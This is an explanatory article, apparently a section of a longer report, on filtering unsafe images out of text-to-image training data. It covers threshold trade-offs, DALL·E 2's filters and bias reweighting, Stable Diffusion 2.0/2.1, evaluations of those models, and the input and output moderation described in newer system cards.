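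Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In the test by Xiang and colleagues, the unedited model had an FID of 14.0, VisualErase 15.5 and SalUn 31.1. Both methods used unsafe pictures in training, so using them does not by itself determine how much image quality suffers. VisualErase's retention loss may explain part of the difference.

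## Released models trained on filtered images

The methods described so far change or steer a model that has already learned to draw unsafe content. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead keep unsafe images out of the training data. If an image classifier selects the images to remove, it does so by their visual features, regardless of the captions' wording or language. OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, released models trained this way in 2022.

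### Setting the threshold

The classifier scores every training image from 0 to 1, with higher scores for images more likely to be unsafe. The developer chooses a threshold, drops every image that scores above it, and trains the generator on the rest. Earlier examples used a classifier's score to adjust a generator's weights, but here the score only determines which images are in the training data.

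A lower threshold removes more unsafe images but also more harmless ones. The table uses invented figures for a collection of one million images, 20,000 of them unsafe.

| Threshold | Unsafe images left in | Harmless images discarded | Harmless share of discarded images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 12,000 | 980 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 9,800 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 49,000 | 71 |

Even the strictest threshold leaves some unsafe images in the data. In a collection of 300 million images, the same error rates would leave 120,000 unsafe ones, which the model could still learn from.

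The discarded harmless images are also disproportionately pictures of people, because a nudity classifier makes most of its mistakes on images of people. Filtering therefore causes a kind of over-erasure before training starts. If 300,000 of the harmless images show people, and people appear in 40,000 of the 49,000 discarded at the lowest threshold, the model loses 13% of its harmless pictures of people but only 1.3% of its other harmless images.

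### DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a post from June 2022, describes filters for graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI started with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category and improved the classifiers in two ways:

- To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged at a very low threshold. Most of these were harmless.
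- To find unsafe images that the classifier missed, the team trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which unsafe examples they tended to get wrong. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images and had people label those.

The second step partly addresses the problem that example pictures may not cover a concept, because it extends coverage around known mistakes. It could still miss unsafe content unlike anything in the labelled set.

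OpenAI set strict thresholds because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. The tests that recovered erased concepts from edited models support that reasoning. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content rules. Which images are removed matters more than how many. When OpenAI separately removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, human evaluators slightly preferred the resulting model.

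To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. This is the cleanest comparison available for a released system's filter, because only the training data differed. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, but the post gives no figures for the reduction.

The comparison also showed that filtering could increase gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions of the remaining images and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%, although the filters did not use the captions. OpenAI suggested that the original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers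 themselves may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two explanations for a later model.

The correction gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had made rarer. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its answer to set each image's weight in training:

weight = probability of unfiltered / probability of filtered

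If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as if it appeared four times. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier that could recognise only broad categories. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would not correct anything, because it would give every remaining image the same weight.

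With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples. Reweighting can only give extra weight to images that remain, so it can't restore kinds of pictures that the filter removed completely, such as harmless photographs of swimmers if none were left.

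This correction is hard to judge from DALL·E 2's public images because OpenAI also changed how the system handled prompts about people. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a step for prompts that specify neither race nor gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal tests, users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after OpenAI added this step.

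### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images that the nonprofit LAION assembled, and published the thresholds it used to filter them. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1 on the score from LAION's classifier for pornographic images. The training set also excluded images with an aesthetic score below 4.5.

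The strict threshold had the drawback that the worked example suggests. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), version 2.0 was much better at buildings, wildlife and landscapes, but the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. After complaints, Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1, which it released a few weeks after 2.0.

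Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a hosted copy of the model card, lists 55,000 more training steps at a threshold of 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier scores as almost certainly unsafe. Those last steps were about 8% of the total training for versions 2.0 and 2.1 combined. Calling version 2.1 a model trained on filtered data is correct but incomplete, because its final training data probably included a fair amount of nudity.

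Users also noticed that popular prompts naming artists no longer worked as before in version 2.0. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that Stability AI had not selectively removed artists from the data. Version 2's new text encoder is a more likely reason. A user comparing version 2.0 with an earlier one might easily have blamed the filter for the lost styles.

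Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, answered critics of the filter by pointing out that anyone could train the model further on explicit images. This limits what filtering can achieve for public models, since users can add the missing content back. He also argued that nobody had explained why a public model should learn from both explicit images and pictures of children. That is a good argument for filtering, because a generator can combine things it has learned separately.

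### Did the filter make Stable Diffusion safer?

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,334 prompts chosen because they were likely to produce unsafe images. They generated ten images per prompt with each version and classified them using Stable Diffusion's standard safety checker, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of preset unsafe concepts.

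| Version | Filter on training images | Training data | Size of image network | Images flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | English part of LAION | 860 million weights | 20.9 |
| 2.1 | Threshold of 0.1, then 0.98 | LAION-5B | 865 million weights | 14.4 |
| XL | Undisclosed | Proprietary | 2.6 billion weights | 11.3 |

The share of flagged images fell by 31% between versions 1.5 and 2.1, a smaller reduction than most erasure methods achieve. Version 2.1 also did worse than ESD in SafeGen's tests.

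The size of the reduction depends on the classifier used to measure it. On a sample of 2,250 images, the standard checker measured a 43% reduction between versions 1.5 and 2.1, and another classifier measured 24%. Wu and colleagues preferred the standard checker because it agreed with human labels on 80% of images, compared with 74% for the other. But 85% of the labelled images were safe, so a checker that never flagged anything would have agreed with the labels more often than either classifier did. Both classifiers rank the versions in the same order, which is more convincing than either percentage.

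Several changes other than the filter could explain the improvement. Version 2.1 had a different text encoder and a different selection of captioned images. Version XL had a much larger image network and undisclosed training data, so Wu and colleagues could only guess that its developers had filtered the images or added more art. A new encoder can make a model look safer by handling explicit words differently, much as Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked safe with Chinese prompts. Wu and colleagues examined the safe images XL produced for 21 sexually explicit prompts and found that, for 19 of them, the images only partly matched the prompt. XL may never have learned the explicit content, or it may not connect that content with the words in the prompts.

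Some evidence suggests that filtering mattered. LAION's labels covered sexual content, which is also where the images improved. Two of the researchers also looked at images from 30 prompts covering five kinds of unsafe content, and found similar levels of unsafe content in all three versions for violent, disturbing, hateful and political prompts. A better encoder or a larger network would probably have changed those categories too. The test is small and relies on the researchers' own judgment, but a filter for sexual images explains this pattern more easily than a general improvement does.

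Version 2.1 still drew nude figures for prompts that named certain artists, sometimes even when the prompt asked for clothes. Wu and colleagues think the model learned to connect those artists' styles with nudity. The filter may be partly responsible. If LAION's classifier missed painted nudes as often as the classifiers Qu and colleagues tested, nude paintings would be more likely than nude photographs to pass the filter, especially at a threshold of 0.98.

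The gender results partly resemble what OpenAI found. Wu and colleagues prompted each version for ten occupations. Two occupations produced images of only one gender in version 1.5, compared with seven in version 2.1 and eight in XL. Every occupation that newly became single-gender became all male, except housekeepers, who were all women in version 2.1. Between versions 1.5 and 2.1, the share of women fell for six of the ten occupations, as would tend to happen if a filter removed more women than men. But the share rose from 2% to 9% for chief executives, an example where OpenAI saw a decrease. The new text encoder or the different training data could also explain the changes.

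Comparing versions 2.0 and 2.1 would isolate the filter's effect better, but Wu and colleagues did not test version 2.0. According to *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022), Stability AI's page for the code, the two versions have the same architecture and number of weights, and version 2.1 continues the training of 2.0 under a looser filter. They also differ in the amount of training, so the best control would be a copy of version 2.0 trained for the same number of extra steps with the strict filter.

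Version 2.1 would not be a good test of protection across languages, because it learned mainly from English captions and follows prompts in other languages much less well.

### What developers disclose about newer systems

OpenAI still filters its training data, but its recent documents cover checks during use in much more detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, mentions safety classifiers that help keep harmful material, including sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. It does not specify whether these classifiers analyze images, captions or both. It also gives no thresholds, share of images removed or comparison with an unfiltered model. The card describes no concept erasure or training on pairs of images.

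During use, a language model first refuses requests that break the rules. A second model, which reads text and images, then checks the prompt and any uploaded picture, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives the results for one of the two Images 2.5 models, in per cent.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
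|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
| All types | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |

For sexual prompts, blocking accounts for nearly all the protection in these figures. The blocked group seems to include requests refused before any image existed, so the results can't show whether the model would have drawn explicit pictures without blocking, or what it learned from its filtered data. The sexual figures are consistent with a test of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% would be one image, and the figure for the earlier Images 2.0 would be four. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in how often unsafe images reached the user.

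These checks are a continuation of older ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that its safeguards build on those for Images 1.5. A newer model, Images 2.6, followed in November 2026 and has its own system card. The scale of use makes small failure rates important: OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. (The rates in the table come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they do not predict how many of those images are unsafe.)

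Runway, which makes video generators, also checks inputs and outputs. In *Moderation in Real Time*, McDowell (2026) describes a system for video that people watch as the model generates it. The system sends frames to a classifier as the video plays and stops the stream if the classifier finds a problem. It also checks the complete video before anyone can download it, because frames that look harmless separately may be unsafe together.

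Developers can filter training images in the same way for diffusion and autoregressive generators, which is an advantage over many erasure methods. For example, methods that edit a diffusion model's noise predictions do not apply directly to the image generator in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which is autoregressive, like LlamaGen. The effects of filtering also stay with a model after its weights become public, unlike checks on prompts and finished images.
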